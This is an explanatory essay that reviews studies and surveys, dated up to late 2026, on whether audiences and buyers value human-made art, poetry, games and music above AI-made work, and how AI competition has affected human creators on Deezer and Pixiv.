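Most pictures online have no reliable label, so people have to guess who made them. In autumn 2024 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, posted an "AI Art Turing Test" of 50 pictures, 24 by people and 26 by AI. The human works ranged from Renaissance paintings to digital illustrations. Alexander left out AI pictures with obvious faults such as malformed hands. Readers said whether a human or an AI had made each picture, and at the end they named their favourite. The median score among the 11,123 respondents was 60%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

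Chen and colleagues reanalysed the answers in October 2026, concentrating on the 9,152 people who had named a favourite picture and judged who made it. These people called their favourite human-made 76.6% of the time, while other respondents called the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time.

A raw difference like this can mislead, since some people say "human" more readily than others and some pictures look more human to everybody. The researchers therefore used a regression with fixed effects:

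judged human = β × favourite + respondent effect + picture effect + error.

"Judged human" is 1 if the respondent called the picture human-made and 0 otherwise, and "favourite" is 1 only for the picture the respondent liked best. The respondent effect is a separate number for each person that reflects how readily they say "human". The picture effect is a separate number for each picture that reflects how human it looks to people in general. β measures the association between a picture being a respondent's favourite and that respondent judging it human-made, after accounting for both effects.

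For example, suppose 70% of people call a picture human-made, and one respondent says "human" 12 percentage points less often than average. The model predicts a chance of about 70 − 12 = 58% that this respondent will call the picture human-made. If the picture is the respondent's favourite, the chance rises by β, estimated at 22.1 percentage points, to about 80%.

Fixed effects do not remove everything that might link the two answers. Somebody who loves classical painting might call all classical-looking pictures human-made and also choose one as a favourite. To check this, Chen and colleagues grouped pictures that the same people tended to call human-made, and compared each favourite only with other pictures in its group. The estimate fell only to between 19 and 20 points. It was 22.6 points among people who had seen none of the pictures before, so recognising famous paintings cannot be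 the whole explanation. The link was positive for all 50 pictures and about as strong for AI-made favourites as for human-made ones.

Liking a picture was a poor clue to who had made it. AI had made 55.6% of the favourites, slightly more than its share of the pictures in the test. The most popular picture, an AI-made café by a river, was the favourite of 642 people, and 69% of all respondents thought a human had made it.

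The test also asked people to rate their opinion of AI art "on an artistic level" from 1 (most negative) to 5 (most positive). The last row of the table gives the share of each group who chose an AI-made favourite and believed it was human-made.

| Opinion of AI art | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose an AI-made favourite | 47% | 53% | 55% | 60% | 60% |
| Of these, thought it human-made | 80% | 78% | 69% | 64% | 56% |
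| Did both, as a share of the whole group | 37% | 41% | 38% | 39% | 34% |

If respondents had picked at random, 52% would have had an AI-made favourite. Among the people most hostile to AI art, the share was only 5 points lower. This group had the highest overall score, 63.9%, so they were not careless. But they identified their own AI-made favourites as AI-made only 20% of the time, compared with 44% for the enthusiasts.

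This gap arose partly because the hostile group chose AI pictures that also looked human to other people. But even when judging the same picture, they were 8.9 points more likely than the enthusiasts to think a human had made it. The opinion question was about artistic merit and came after the pictures, so it does not show how many people objected to AI on principle. Someone might have given AI art a low mark because they thought it ugly, without caring who made the pictures they liked.

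### Why people credit a human with what they like

Chen and colleagues consider several explanations for the link between liking a picture and believing that a person made it. People may like a picture more because they think a person made it, as they do when a label tells them so. If so, the link should be strongest among people who dislike AI art, and it was, at 24.8 points in the most hostile group and 16.6 in the most favourable. Participants also named their favourite last, so they could have chosen it from the pictures they had already decided were made by people.

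They may also reason in the opposite direction. If a picture moves them, and they think only a being with feelings could have made something moving, they will conclude that a person made it. This would explain why the link was still fairly strong among people who rated AI art highly. In written comments, some respondents said a picture was human-made because it had, for example, a "gorgeous composition". Of the comments that mentioned beauty, emotion or similar merits, 80% accompanied a verdict of "human", but such comments made up only 1.7% of the 49,268 comments. Far more mentioned technical details such as hands and errors. The link was also present, at 23.4 points, among people who named looking for errors as their main method.

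A third factor could affect both answers. For example, one viewer might see intention in a picture where another does not, and so both like it and think a human made it. Fixed effects cannot remove such personal reactions. Respondents might also have wanted their answers to be consistent, although the order of the questions does not seem to matter much. An earlier experiment with 65 people found the same link whether they rated the images first or guessed their source first.

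Researchers could separate the first two explanations by giving people another reason to feel good, such as pleasant music, and then pointing it out to some of them. People who use their pleasure as evidence of a human maker should rely on it less once they know that some of it came from the music. If the belief that a person made the work comes first and causes the pleasure, pointing out the music should make little difference.

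The respondents were readers of one blog who chose to take a test about AI, and Alexander had picked the pictures to be difficult. The exact figures could easily differ for the general public and for the pictures people normally see. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance, but the sample is large and the result barely changed in their many checks.

### Porter and Machery's poems

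Chen and colleagues found the same link in an experiment on poetry that Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published in 2024. Participants read five poems by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Lasky, and five that ChatGPT 3.5 had written in the styles of other poets. They rated each poem for fourteen qualities on seven-point scales. Porter and Machery told one group that named poets had written the poems and another that an AI program had. They told a third group of 230 people nothing about authorship and had them guess it after rating each poem.

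This third group was right 47.3% of the time, slightly worse than chance. They thought that people had written 61% of the AI poems and only 55% of the human ones. They also rated the AI poems higher for quality, at 5.30 out of 7 against 4.18 for the human poems. For each extra point they gave a poem, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to say that a human had written it.

People told that named poets had written the poems rated them 0.81 points higher than people told that an AI had. In the group without labels, people gave 0.89 points more to poems they believed were human than to poems they believed were AI-made, comparing ratings of the same poem. Guessing that a person wrote a poem was therefore associated with about as large a difference in ratings as being told so. The comparison is approximate because the human label usually included a famous name, and some readers would probably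 have rated an unknown poet lower than Shakespeare.

In the blind group, the AI poems led by 1.12 points, which is more than the label's effect of 0.81 points. If the two effects add up, readers who knew the true authorship would still have preferred the AI poems by about 0.3 points. The study used ordinary readers and only ten poems, so it doesn't show that AI had surpassed Shakespeare. But ChatGPT 3.5 was already old in 2024, and newer models can presumably do at least as well with such readers.

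### What happens to the premium when origin is hidden

When origin is hidden, the human premium goes to whichever works seem human, as it would have with Conlon and Schwardmann's computer games. If h is the premium for a work that the buyer believes to be human-made, the average advantage of real human work is

h × (share of human-made works believed human − share of AI-made works believed human).

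The table applies this to the two blind tests, assuming an invented premium of £10.

| Works | Human-made, believed human | AI-made, believed human | Advantage of human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 63% | 42% | £2.10 |
| Favourite pictures | 87% | 68% | £1.90 |
| Poems | 55% | 61% | −£0.60 |

Without reliable labels, human artists would keep only about a fifth of the advantage that such labels would give them. The poets would lose all of it, because their readers' preference for human work would slightly favour the AI.

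The row for favourites is probably closest to a market, since people tend to buy what they like. On average, an AI-made favourite would earn £6.80 of the £10 premium, because 68% of the people who favour it think a human made it. AI art could therefore sell well in an unlabelled market partly because buyers value human work and mistake AI art for it. Those sales wouldn't prove that buyers accepted AI art, just as customers' purchases of cut-ups didn't prove that they accepted cut-ups when hosiers passed them off as fashioned stockings.

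Real buyers may also think about origin less than these participants did. The tests told people that some works were by AI or asked them to guess, but a shopper may assume that every picture is human-made, in which case human work has no advantage. Human authors also lose the premium when readers wrongly suspect them of using AI. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, readers on Amazon can suspect any title because they have no reliable way to check who wrote it.

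Label studies are more useful for predicting what would happen if origin were disclosed. In an experiment that Chen and colleagues cite, people rated an image without knowing who made it, then lowered their ratings when they learned that AI had. Disclosure may lower ratings most for works that people like and wrongly credit to humans. If so, many people who dislike AI art would change their minds about a favourite picture, since 37% of the most hostile group had chosen an AI-made picture that they believed a human had made.

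Predicting how far sales would fall is harder. A difference of a quarter of a point on a five-point scale can't be converted into pounds, and a person who rates a picture lower may still buy it if the human-made alternative costs twice as much. Researchers can find out how much more that person would pay for the human-made picture only by pricing both and charging real money.

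## A market experiment with computer games designed by people and by AI

Conlon and Schwardmann charged real money for small computer games, some designed by people and some by an AI on its own. They ran three studies with 1,025 Americans between July and September 2026 and published the results in October. They wanted to test two common reasons for thinking that human producers will keep a place in the market. One is that people have better taste than an AI, and the other is that buyers want a person to have been involved.

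### Directing a coding agent

Study 1 had 296 participants, who first made games and then bought them. Each participant designed three games by typing messages to a coding agent that ran on Anthropic's AI model Opus 4.8. Each game started from a plain black-and-white one, such as falling blocks or a bat and ball. After each message, the agent rewrote the program, and the participant tried the new version for at least ten seconds before sending another message. The game was final after three rounds.

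Study 2 repeated the design task with 180 people who had creative jobs, of whom 51 worked in video games, 70 were graphic designers and 59 made online content. The 549 people in Study 3 took part only as buyers. Each considered four games from a pool of the professionals' games, the amateurs' games from Study 1 and games that the AI had designed alone.

For the AI-only games, Conlon and Schwardmann gave another Anthropic model, Sonnet 4.6, the same basic game and a prompt to make it "much more creative, engaging, and fun to play". The model's one-paragraph answer went directly to the coding agent. The model could not test or improve the result, so it had only one round of design, compared with three for people.

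### The payment rule

Buyers tried the redesigned game and the basic game it came from, then bid to play the redesigned game for at least a minute. The spinner set a price between nothing and $1. Buyers who bid high enough paid that price out of their earnings from the study and played the redesigned game. The rest paid nothing and played the basic game.

Suppose the redesigned game is worth 40 cents to a buyer. If she bids 60 cents and the spinner stops at 50, she pays 50 cents for something worth 40. If she bids 20 cents and the spinner stops at 30, she misses a game she would have bought at that price. A bid of 40 cents avoids both mistakes. Economists call a rule like this incentive-compatible, because bidding honestly is in the buyer's interest.

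The cost of a dishonest bid is small, however. If every price up to $1 is equally likely, then in dollars

average loss = (bid − true value)² ÷ 2.

A bid that is 20 cents too high or too low costs the buyer 2 cents on average, and one that is off by 10 cents costs half a cent. Buyers had a reason to bid honestly but little reason to work out their bids to within a few cents. This probably made the bids noisier, but it should not have favoured either kind of game.

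### What buyers offered

In Study 1, buyers offered an average of $0.47 for AI-designed games and $0.37 for human-designed ones, a difference of 0.31 standard deviations. Professionals' games did better than amateurs' games, but in Study 3 buyers still bid 0.16 standard deviations less for them than for the AI's games.

Buyers in Study 3 rated the AI's games as more fun, more polished and more creative than those designed by people. Conlon and Schwardmann had expected that human designers might at least produce the best games, since hundreds of different people should have more varied ideas than one model answering the same prompt. They found no group of outstanding human designers.

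The AI may have won by supplying more ideas. Its single message to the coding agent averaged 235 words, while the professionals wrote 89 words per game over all three rounds and the amateurs wrote 60. The result is therefore weaker evidence about taste, because people who spend a few minutes typing short requests haven't shown the best they can do. A designer with a week might have closed the gap, though an employer would have to pay for that week, while the AI's message cost almost nothing.

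### What the makers expected

The makers did not expect this result. Before they saw the AI at work, the amateurs predicted that bids for their own games would be 9 cents higher than bids for the AI's, and the professionals predicted a 17-cent lead. Conlon and Schwardmann paid them for accurate forecasts, so the makers had no reason to exaggerate. The amateurs misjudged the result even though most of them already used AI tools at least monthly.

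The designers' biggest mistake seems to have been overestimating their own games. The amateurs expected average bids of 52 cents and got 37, while the professionals expected 55 and got 35. If the amateurs expected the AI's games to get 9 cents less than their own, they were predicting about 43 cents, not far from the actual 47.

After reading the AI's paragraph, both groups changed their minds and predicted that the AI's game would do better, before they had played it. Conlon and Schwardmann worry that workers who do not expect an AI to outdo them will have little reason to retrain in time. A designer may not know how good an AI's ideas are until seeing a direct comparison, whereas weavers could watch a power loom and count its output.

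The makers also enjoyed the work. In Study 1 they were at least moderately proud of 80.7% of their games and at least moderately enjoyed designing 87.5%. They were willing to pay for a personal link to the game in 71.5% of cases, and to have it posted on a public website in 81.0%. On average they would also have paid 41 cents to do a design task instead of skipping it, but this is weaker evidence of enjoyment, because skipping the task meant giving up a bonus they expected to be worth more than that. The link and the website earned them nothing, so those bids are clearer evidence that people valued having made something.

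Partway through the study, two-thirds of the makers watched the AI design a game. Buyers rated the games these makers designed afterwards as more creative and more polished, though still not as good as the AI's. The makers' pride fell by 0.14 standard deviations, and they offered less to have their games posted. Both declines were small and close to what chance could produce. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that if an AI took over the job, national income would count the better games but not the lost satisfaction of designing them.

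### How large a human premium could remain

A random draw decided which buyers learned who had designed each game. Across Studies 1 and 3, the AI's games led by 6.8 cents in the blind condition and by 6.0 cents in the disclosed condition. Blind buyers could not tell the two kinds of game apart, so any human premium would have raised their bids for both equally. With disclosure, it would have raised bids only for the human-designed games. The average premium is therefore the amount by which disclosure reduced the AI's lead:

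human premium = 6.8 − 6.0 = 0.8 cents.

The buyers in Study 3 who were shown labels generally noticed them. When Conlon and Schwardmann asked them who had designed each game, they remembered correctly for 92.8% of the games.

An estimate close to zero could mean that there is no premium or that the experiment was too imprecise to find one. Conlon and Schwardmann give a p-value of 0.79, which means that a difference at least this large would turn up 79% of the time if the labels had no effect. This implies a standard error, the usual measure of an estimate's imprecision, of about 3 cents. The 95% confidence interval, the range of premiums reasonably compatible with the data, extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. The table repeats these calculations for Study 1 alone, with all figures in cents.

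| Buyers | AI's lead, blind | AI's lead, disclosed | Human premium | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studies 1 and 3 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 0.8 | −5 to 7 |
| Study 1 only | 11.8 | 7.5 | 4.3 | −4 to 13 |

A premium of 7 cents would be nearly a fifth of what buyers offered for a human-designed game in Study 1, and 13 cents would be more than a third. Many businesses would welcome the chance to charge a fifth more for the same product. With a standard error of 3 cents, the combined studies had a good chance of detecting a premium only if it was about 8 cents or more. *Production with and by AI* (Conlon 2026), the experiment's public registration, has no entry in the field for the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect.

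Conlon and Schwardmann write in one heading that consumers "do not intrinsically prefer human-made products". Their data support only the weaker claim they make elsewhere, that they found no evidence of such a preference. They have much stronger evidence that buyers who knew who had designed each game still offered clearly more for the AI's, which may matter more to human designers. Any premium these buyers placed on human-made games was too small to make up for the difference in quality, and in an ordinary market the AI's games would probably be cheaper as well.

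The average could also hide a minority who care a great deal. If one buyer in ten would pay a premium of 40 cents and the rest would pay none, the average would be 4 cents, well inside the interval. That minority could support some human designers, much as a small group of rich customers kept buying real lace after most women had switched to imitations.

### Why this experiment might miss a premium

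In Study 1, the label for a human-designed game said that another participant had designed it and had "worked with an AI, just like you did". The coding agent wrote the program for every game, so the two kinds differed only in who had supplied the ideas. Buyers were therefore not paying for handwork, and perhaps saw little effort to admire in three short messages. Most of the label experiments that found a preference for human work compared people with machines, rather than people using an AI with an AI alone.

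In the experiments reported in *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, people valued pictures less when they were labelled as involving AI, even if the AI had only helped a human artist. If buyers of games felt the same way, the words "worked with an AI" may have removed much of the premium for the human designers' games. But the same experiments found that people gave the human partner more credit if they had first considered art that an AI had made alone. Conlon and Schwardmann's buyers often saw both kinds of game, which should have helped the human designers. A third set of games, coded by people without AI, would have settled the question, although few participants could have made such a game in the time available.

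Players also had little reason to care about a game they would play alone for about a minute. Granulo and colleagues had found a weaker preference for human work in products that do not express the buyer's identity. Nobody else would know which game a buyer had chosen, so Veblen's theory of display would also predict no premium. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas forecasts growing demand for human work partly because people value exclusive things. He reports that being the only copy raised bids by 44% for a human-made art print, but by only 21% for an AI-generated one. A game on a website lacks this exclusivity because it is easy to copy, whoever designed it.

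Nobody could bid more than $1, so the sums were small. Conlon and Schwardmann reply that they were not trivial for what buyers got in return. An American cinema ticket costs about 18 cents a minute, half of what buyers offered for a minute with a human-designed game instead of the free one. The low cost should also have made it easier to favour human designers.

The payment rule in Study 1 let buyers favor human designers at little cost. The maker of a game received the buyer's whole bid as a bonus, while the buyer paid only the spinner's price. A buyer who knew that a person had designed the game could therefore raise her bid by 10 cents, which gave the maker an extra 10 cents, and lose only half a cent on average. Few buyers probably worked this out. But in Study 3 the researchers told some buyers that the maker would receive their bid and told others that their bid would not affect the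 maker's pay. There was no detectable difference in how the two groups treated the human-designed games.

Conlon and Schwardmann argue that other parts of the design also favoured the human makers. The buyers in Study 1 had just designed games themselves, so they knew what the work involved and might have felt some solidarity with the other makers. They might instead have seen them as rivals, but the buyers in Study 3, who had never made a game, showed no detectable premium for human-made games either.

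The researchers accept that the experiment compressed a market into a few minutes, and they are unsure how far the results apply to music and books, where a few stars earn much of the money. They also think buyers might care more if they knew the maker. Some lace patrons had sent customers portraits of the lacemakers, but buyers in the experiment knew only that the designer was another participant.

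### AI labels on Steam

Steam, a large online shop for computer games, has required developers to disclose their use of generative AI since January 2024. According to *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026), about one in five games released there in 2025 carried a disclosure, and disclosed games had grossed an estimated $660 million in total. Developers report their own use of AI and Steam enforces the rule loosely, so the true numbers are probably higher.

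Players may buy fewer games labelled as using AI than they would without the label. PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam* describes an analysis by Ross Burton of the market-data firm Game Oracle, who compared 9,879 paid games from January to October 2025. The raw differences between games with and without the label were slight, but after Burton adjusted for publisher, the developer's experience and the type of game, labelled games had about 53% fewer reviews, which are a rough guide to sales. The gap was largest for the most promising games, and the label made no difference for poor ones.

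Such a large effect would be hard to reconcile with the experiment, but the label may not have caused all of it. A team that is short of money is more likely to use AI art and less able to advertise, and the adjustments would only partly account for this. The comparison of ratings has a similar problem. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* found that the share of positive reviews was 11.9 percentage points lower for games that disclosed AI use than for a control group, but warned that the control group consisted of unusually well-liked games.

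Some players object to the AI itself. Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026), in *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, found more criticism of AI in the negative reviews of games that disclosed using it. These complaints don't measure how many sales the label prevented, since a player who refuses to buy a game on principle is unlikely to review it.

The two results could both be right, because Conlon and Schwardmann's buyers tried each game before they bid. They already knew whether it was fun, so the label could change their bid only if they cared who had designed it. A shopper on Steam usually decides from a description and some pictures, and may take the AI label as a sign of a careless game. The same may happen with advertising, where one study found that labelling an ad as AI-generated cut clicks by 31% (The Decoder, *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated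 cuts clicks by 31 percent*).

Steam could test this by offering free demos of some labelled games, chosen at random. A good demo should win back many shoppers who avoid the label because they expect a bad game, but it should make little difference to those who object to AI on principle, even if they enjoy it.

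## AI-made music and pictures: what people say and what they buy

Like the players who object to AI in games, many Americans are wary of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% thought too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was too fast. Eight in ten adults also wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. These opinions, which people hold as citizens, don't show whether the same people will play an AI-made song or buy an AI-made picture.

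### Worry and use

Poll results depend partly on the answers that pollsters offer, so Roser (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, leaving out any poll that people could sign up to join. In all five, more Americans had a negative view of AI than a positive one, but the size of the positive group varied a lot. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle answer. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected the opposite. The two questions differ, but many in Pew's middle group would probably lean towards AI if they had to choose.

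Opinion has become more negative since Pew first asked its question, in slightly different words, in 2021. The concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one then, and by more than five to one now. Some of this concern has little to do with what people might buy. In September 2026, 73% of respondents told Quinnipiac they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Someone with that fear might want strict laws on AI laboratories and still see no harm in an AI-made birthday card.

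Meanwhile, more people are using AI. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees said they used it at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it daily (Kemp, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Gallup, 2026). Frequent users said they spent less time searching and writing. A separate two-year study found that 28% of employees used AI weekly (reported in Chalfant, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, 2026). Outside work, about one adult in four used a chatbot every day, although more adults expected AI to affect them badly than well (Pew Research Center, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026).

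Gallup has found a similar contrast between countries. People in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about AI's future effects, according to Gault (2026) in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*. This compares national averages, so it does not show that daily users are themselves more fearful.

Using an AI tool also differs from buying an AI-made work. An employee who drafts a report with a chatbot is more like a manufacturer who installs a power loom than a shopper who buys the cloth. The employee saves time, can correct the result, and may be following an employer's instructions. The colleague who reads the report consumes AI-made writing, perhaps without knowing it.

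People also have reasons for keeping a task to themselves that do not apply to a purchase. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults who had used AI before about nine tasks an AI agent might do for them, each from a different area of life. They were more willing to hand over messages and travel arrangements than health or professional work. People were more willing to delegate if they expected to save money, and less willing if they thought they would lose some personal fulfilment. An amateur songwriter might refuse to let an AI write songs for them because they would lose that fulfilment, but they would not lose it by listening to an AI song that somebody else had made.

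Some products fall between a tool and a finished work. The AI music app Suno, which has 25 million users, makes songs on request, so the person who orders a song is often its first listener. In March 2025 OpenAI released an image generator that could redraw pictures in the style of the Japanese film studio Ghibli. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had gained a million users in an hour (Kim, Jin and Lee 2026, *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*). These users wanted pictures they knew were made by AI, but few would otherwise have hired an illustrator, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of what people choose when human and AI pictures are both on offer.

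### What listeners say about AI music

The largest recent survey about a particular AI product is on music. The French streaming service Deezer commissioned it from the pollster Ipsos, which questioned 9,000 people in eight countries. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that 80% wanted labels on AI music, whether an AI had made the whole track or only helped. 60% thought that fully AI-generated tracks did not belong in the major charts alongside human-made tracks, and 69% believed that such music threatened artists' livelihoods.

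The public does not seem to treat "AI music" as a single product. If their favourite artist used AI to create a full track with little human involvement, 54% of people would find it unacceptable, but 45% would accept the same artist using AI to produce, mix or master a track. Many people who dislike the idea of a fully generated song may already enjoy songs that an engineer mixed with AI.

Among people who use streaming services, 72% wanted to know when a service was recommending a fully AI-generated track. Only 41% wanted to filter such tracks out, and 61% said they would listen to one at least once out of curiosity. Wanting labels is therefore a poor measure of whether people would refuse to listen. In France, 88% wanted labels on fully AI-generated music and 90% wanted them on AI-assisted music, which people generally find more acceptable.

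Attitudes differ widely by country and can change fast. In Brazil, 61% agreed that AI could be a valuable tool for making music, compared with 35% across all eight countries. In the United States, the share fell by 17 percentage points in a year, to 37%. Over the same year, the share of people across the eight countries who had used AI at least a few times rose by 12 points, to 84%, so more experience with AI tools has evidently not made Americans like AI music more.

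Deezer presents itself as a defender of human artists and licenses its AI-detection software to other companies, so it benefits from public concern about unlabelled AI music. That doesn't make the survey answers wrong, but supporting a label required little of respondents, just as signing a coupon required little of filmgoers in 1930.

Deezer also compared what people believe with what they have saved. In the survey, 74% of streaming users did not think they had any fully AI-generated music in their playlists. Of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% had at least one such track. If the two groups were alike, at least 31% of users would have AI tracks without thinking they did, because 74% and 57% add up to 131%.

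The comparison exaggerates how much AI music people have chosen. One track in a library of thousands is enough to put a person in the 57%. The figure is also very sensitive to mistakes by Deezer's detector. Suppose that everyone had 1,000 songs, all human-made, and that the detector wrongly flagged one human-made song in a thousand. The share of people who appeared to have an AI track would be

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

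With one mistake in ten thousand, it would be about 10%. The detector may well be more accurate than this, but counting people with at least one AI track magnifies any errors. The share of all saved tracks that are AI-made would be more useful.

People may save AI songs without realising it. In the 2025 edition of the survey, participants heard two AI songs and one human-made song without labels, and 97% could not tell the difference. If they had to judge each song, someone guessing at random would get all three right one time in eight, so the 3% success rate suggests that at least one of the songs misled people. But with only three songs, the result depends heavily on which ones the organisers picked.

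### Uploads, plays and fraud

When Deezer introduced its detector in January 2025, it was receiving about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. The number has since risen ninefold.

| Month | AI tracks uploaded each day | Share of all uploads |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% |
| November 2025 | over 50,000 | 34% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% |
| April 2026 | about 70,000 | 44% |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days |

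The daily figure for April 2026 is a rough conversion from the two million tracks a month reported in Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*. AI tracks first made up more than half of a day's uploads in July, according to Belfiore's *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* (2026). Deezer also announced then that it would delete tracks linked to fraud and tracks that nobody had played for months.

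Listening to AI music has not kept pace with uploads. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that fully AI-generated tracks still accounted for only 1 to 3% of plays on Deezer in October 2026. Deezer had given the same range in January, when it was receiving a third fewer AI tracks. The share of plays could have risen a lot within that range, but Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) also reports no sustained rise in listening to match the uploads.

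Most of the plays were not by people. Deezer found that up to 85% of plays of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% of plays across its whole catalogue, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. Fraudsters upload songs and have computer programs play them over and over to collect royalties. The method works because Spotify, Apple Music and several other services pay artists from a shared pool, in proportion to their share of all plays:

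artist's payment = royalty pool × artist's plays ÷ all plays.

If a month's royalty pool is €1 million and there are 100 million genuine plays, each play earns 1 cent. A fraudster who adds a million fake plays collects about €9,900, and every other artist's income falls by about 1%. As WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, points out, the pool is finite, so the money comes from honest artists, their labels and their publishers. Musicians can lose income to AI songs in this way even if no listener prefers one. Deezer tries to prevent this by excluding plays it identifies as fraudulent from its royalty calculations.

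These figures allow a rough estimate of how much people really listen to AI music. If AI tracks get 1 to 3% of plays and 85% of those are fake, genuine plays of AI tracks make up 0.15 to 0.45% of all plays. Genuine plays of every kind make up 92%. So the AI share of genuine listening is between

0.15 ÷ 92 ≈ 0.16% and 0.45 ÷ 92 ≈ 0.49%,

or somewhere between one play in 600 and one in 200. It could be higher, because 85% is Deezer's upper figure. In November 2025 the company had put the fraudulent share at up to 70%, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* (2025). That would double the estimate, to between about one play in 300 and one in 100.

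The same numbers imply that AI tracks accounted for between a tenth and a third of all fraudulent plays on Deezer. AI has made it cheap to produce songs for fake listeners, but most of the streaming fraud on the service involved other music.

### Why people play so few AI songs

AI tracks make up half of uploads to Deezer but less than 1% of genuine listening. This gap does not by itself show that listeners reject AI music, because new songs by unknown acts rarely find many listeners, whoever makes them. Suppose that 990 of every 1,000 plays go to acts people already know, and 10 go to recent uploads by unknown acts. If half of those uploads are AI-made and listeners do not care who made a song, AI tracks will get 5 plays in 1,000, or 0.5%, which is the top of Deezer's range. These numbers are invented but not unrealistic. To detect rejection, researchers would have to compare AI tracks with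 human-made tracks by equally obscure acts.

Deezer also makes AI songs harder to find. It has excluded them from its automatic recommendations and editors' playlists since 2025, and it keeps them out of its charts, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand* (2026) reports. Subscribers can still find them by searching, following a link or importing a playlist. But someone who never searches for new music will seldom hear an AI track on Deezer, and so will have little chance to accept or refuse one. If the major charts also left out AI tracks, as 60% of people want, they could no longer show whether an AI song had become popular.

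Many of the tracks may also be poor, or at least made with little thought for listeners. Deezer believes that people upload them mainly to commit fraud, and a song that only a computer program will play does not need to be good. If so, the AI songs that people might enjoy are a small part of the total, and AI's share of uploads is irrelevant to whether the public accepts AI music.

A human premium could also explain the low figures, but it would not have to be large. Subscribers pay the same fee whether they play human-made or AI-made songs, so anyone who would pay even a penny more for a human song will choose it over an equally good AI one. Even if most listeners do this, we learn little about how many would pay more for a human-only service.

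Streaming services could separate these explanations by adding good AI tracks to the recommendations of randomly chosen subscribers and showing the AI label to only half of those subscribers. If the people who saw the label skipped the songs more often, they would be reacting to how the music was made. If both groups skipped the songs equally often, and more often than comparable human songs, they would be reacting to the music itself.

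### Illustrators on Pixiv

Picture makers have faced AI competition for longer than most musicians. Many have objected, often to how companies built the tools. Megumi Ishitani, a director of the Japanese animated series *One Piece*, called the use of AI to make Ghibli-style images "unauthorized" and said that it "tarnishes Ghibli". Universal Music Group and Warner Music Group sued Suno on similar grounds, alleging that it infringed copyright when it trained its models, and *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft over their use of its articles. Kim and colleagues cite a count of at least 40 pending cases around the world. The musicians of 1930 had to persuade audiences that canned music was worse, but a copyright owner could win in court even if the public loved the product.

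Kim and colleagues studied how AI images affected working illustrators on Pixiv, the world's largest website for art in the style of Japanese comics and animation. It is free to view, and artists use it to attract followers, some of whom then pay for subscriptions, commissions or books. On 3 October 2022, an American company released the NovelAI Image Generator, which was much better at this style than earlier tools and cost as little as $10 a month. That November, AI made about 22% of the new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4% of the new comics. The generator was less suited to comics because it gave slightly different results each time, so a character's hair or clothes could change between panels.

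This difference gave the three economists a comparison group. Anything that affected the whole site, such as a holiday, should have affected illustrators and comic artists alike, while AI should mainly have affected illustrators. The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the two changes:

effect = (illustrators' uploads after ÷ before) ÷ (comic artists' uploads after ÷ before) − 1.

For example, if illustrators' uploads fell by 11% and comic artists' by 1%, the effect would be 0.89 ÷ 0.99 − 1, or a fall of 10.1%. Kim and colleagues estimated the same effect after adjusting for differences between individual artists and for the changing popularity of each series, such as Pokémon. Their data covered more than 700,000 artists who had posted before the launch, and uploads by the two groups had followed similar trends until then.

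The fall was 14.3% for commercial illustrators, most of whose posts had linked to sites where they sold their work, and 9.4% for the others. The most prolific 1% of illustrators cut their uploads by about 15%, while the less productive half increased theirs by about 7%. The researchers suggest that less experienced artists may have used AI to help with sketches or details, though they call this speculative.

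Fewer than 0.5% of established artists posted mainly AI images after the launch, although some may have used AI in ways the data do not record. Newcomers posted nearly all the AI illustrations, averaging 15 a month each, compared with 1.6 for established illustrators.

### Bookmarks as a measure of taste

Pixiv viewers can bookmark a picture they like, which adds it to a personal collection. After the launch, human-made illustrations received between 28.5% and 32.4% fewer bookmarks per post than they would have if they had followed the trend for comics, a much larger fall than the one in uploads.

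Viewers did not have to prefer AI pictures for this to happen. Imagine that they make a fixed number of bookmarks and spread them evenly over new posts. If AI makes 22% of illustrations, human illustrators keep 78% of the bookmarks for illustrations. Comic artists, by the same reasoning, keep 96% of theirs. The difference-in-differences estimate would then be

0.78 ÷ 0.96 − 1 ≈ −19%.

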